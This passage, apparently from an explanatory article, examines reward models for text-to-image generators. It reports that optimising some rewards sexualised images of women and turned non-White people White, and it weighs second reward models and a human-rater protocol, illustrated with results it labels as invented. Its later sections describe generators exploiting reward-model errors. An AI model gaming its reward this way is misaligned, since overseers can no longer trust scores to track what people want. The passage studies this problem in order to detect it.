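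One experiment used prompts that specified a person's race and gender. Optimising PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier marked as not safe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Some images showed women with less clothing than before, or in sexualised poses that the prompt hadn't mentioned.

Another experiment used prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", with starting noise chosen to produce a person of a particular race. The table shows how often people who weren't White at the start appeared White at the end, averaged over Asian, Black and Latino people. (I calculated the last two figures from the published results for each group.)

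| Score being optimised | Changed to White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Control score based only on fine detail | 20% |

White people nearly always stayed White with HPS (99.1%) and ImageReward (96.7%). The control score was not learned from people or images, so its 20% suggests how often the process changes apparent race without any learned bias. PickScore did no worse than the control on race, although it sexualised women the most.

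Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of nearly matching images that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest even for prompts with words such as "dishonest", so the advantage didn't depend on whether the description was flattering. A slight advantage like this might barely affect accuracy on a test set, but repeated optimisation can amplify it until the image shows a different person.

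A classifier based on CLIP labeled race by comparing the images with photographs of people who had stated their own race, and it may have mislabeled some images. But these errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between HPS and the control. Raters comparing images side by side could easily miss the change, since one image of a White doctor gives them no reason to object. They would need to see many images for the same prompt to notice it.

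### Can a second reward model catch the problem?

Developers often score the trained generator with a reward model that they didn't use in training. This can work. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, PickScore rose with the training reward at first, then stalled or fell. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026), PickScore also fell when excessive training over-saturated the colours, and HPS v2 behaved similarly.

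A second reward model catches a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two reward models are each wrong on 20% of image pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of pairs, so the second catches four fifths of the first one's errors. If both are wrong on the same 15% of pairs, the second catches only a quarter. HPS would therefore be a poor check on ImageReward's tendency to make people White, because it has the same tendency.

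Developers can measure this overlap on held-out votes, although training may find errors that those votes don't cover. Different training data should reduce the overlap, and a different base model may too. *DiT-Reward* (2026) built a reward model on an image generator and fitted it to the same data as HPSv3, whose base model reads images and text. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with each reward and compared the results at 18 stages. GPT-5's average score was 7.41 with DiT-Reward and 7.18 with HPSv3, and Gemini 3 Flash also favoured DiT-Reward. The researchers suggest that their reward is better at judging structure, while HPSv3 is better at judging whether an image follows the prompt.

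A reward model can also stop being a good check once developers train a generator to score well on it. HPS v2 scores fell for over-saturated images in the finite-difference study, but kept rising in *Pref-GRPO*, where HPS v2 was the training reward. Developers would weaken the second reward model as a check in the same way if they added it to the training reward or repeatedly chose the generator version it scored highest.

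AI judges don't settle the matter either, because they disagree. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2 on a preference reward alone, the version trained on the Arena reward had the higher win rate with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, but the version trained on PickScore had the higher win rate with GPT-5.4.

### Checking with people during training

Human checks of trained generators vary greatly in strength. Ban and colleagues had Arena users compare images without knowing which system made them. Han and colleagues used 30 prompts and one rater, who was an author of the paper. The rater usefully judged text accuracy and visual quality separately, but the protocol includes no mention of hiding which method made each image. Even if a method won 18 of 30 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate would be about 42% to 78%, without accounting for the rater's taste or stake in the result.

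In the finite-difference study, people supplied the reward by judging the generator's current images during training, so there was no fixed reward model to exploit. It is still unclear whether other people would like the results.

A stronger check would follow human preference throughout training:

1. Save the generator at several stages, and use each version to make images for the same 300 new prompts.
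2. Recruit one group of raters who supplied votes for the reward and another group who didn't.
3. Show each image beside the untrained generator's image for the same prompt, in random order and without labels. Ask which is better overall, which fits the prompt better and which looks better.
4. Plot each group's win rates against the average reward.
5. Show raters sets of images for some prompts, to reveal whether the images have become too alike or show only one kind of person.

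With five trained stages and three votes per prompt from each group, step 3 takes 9,000 comparisons. At the $0.50 per judgment that Arabzadeh and colleagues paid, this would cost $4,500 if answering all three questions counts as one judgment. Here are some invented results for the overall question:

| Training step | Average reward | Win rate with old raters | Win rate with new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
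| 30 | 0.6 | 58% | 56% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 63% | 58% |
| 90 | 1.2 | 68% | 54% |
| 120 | 1.5 | 59% | 46% |
| 150 | 1.8 | 45% | 37% |

Between steps 60 and 90, the old raters like the images more while the new raters seem to like them less, which suggests that training is fitting the old raters' taste. After step 90, win rates fall in both groups, so the generator is probably exploiting errors in the reward to produce images that neither group likes. A check with only new raters would show the decline but not separate these two causes.

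Each win rate comes from 900 votes, so its standard error is about 1.6 points if the votes are independent, and probably more if raters differ. The new raters' drop from 58% to 54% could be due to chance, but the 14-point gap between the groups at step 90 probably isn't.

A developer who wants to please new raters would stop near step 60, then test that version again with fresh prompts and raters, because choosing the best of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is. If all five stages were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest win rate would be about two points too high on average. Ban and colleagues chose their best version on one set of prompts, where it won 66.0% of comparisons, then tested it on 791 prompts from another benchmark, where it won 60.1%. They think the new prompts left less room for improvement because they were simpler. Choosing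 the version with the highest win rate may also explain a point or so of the drop.
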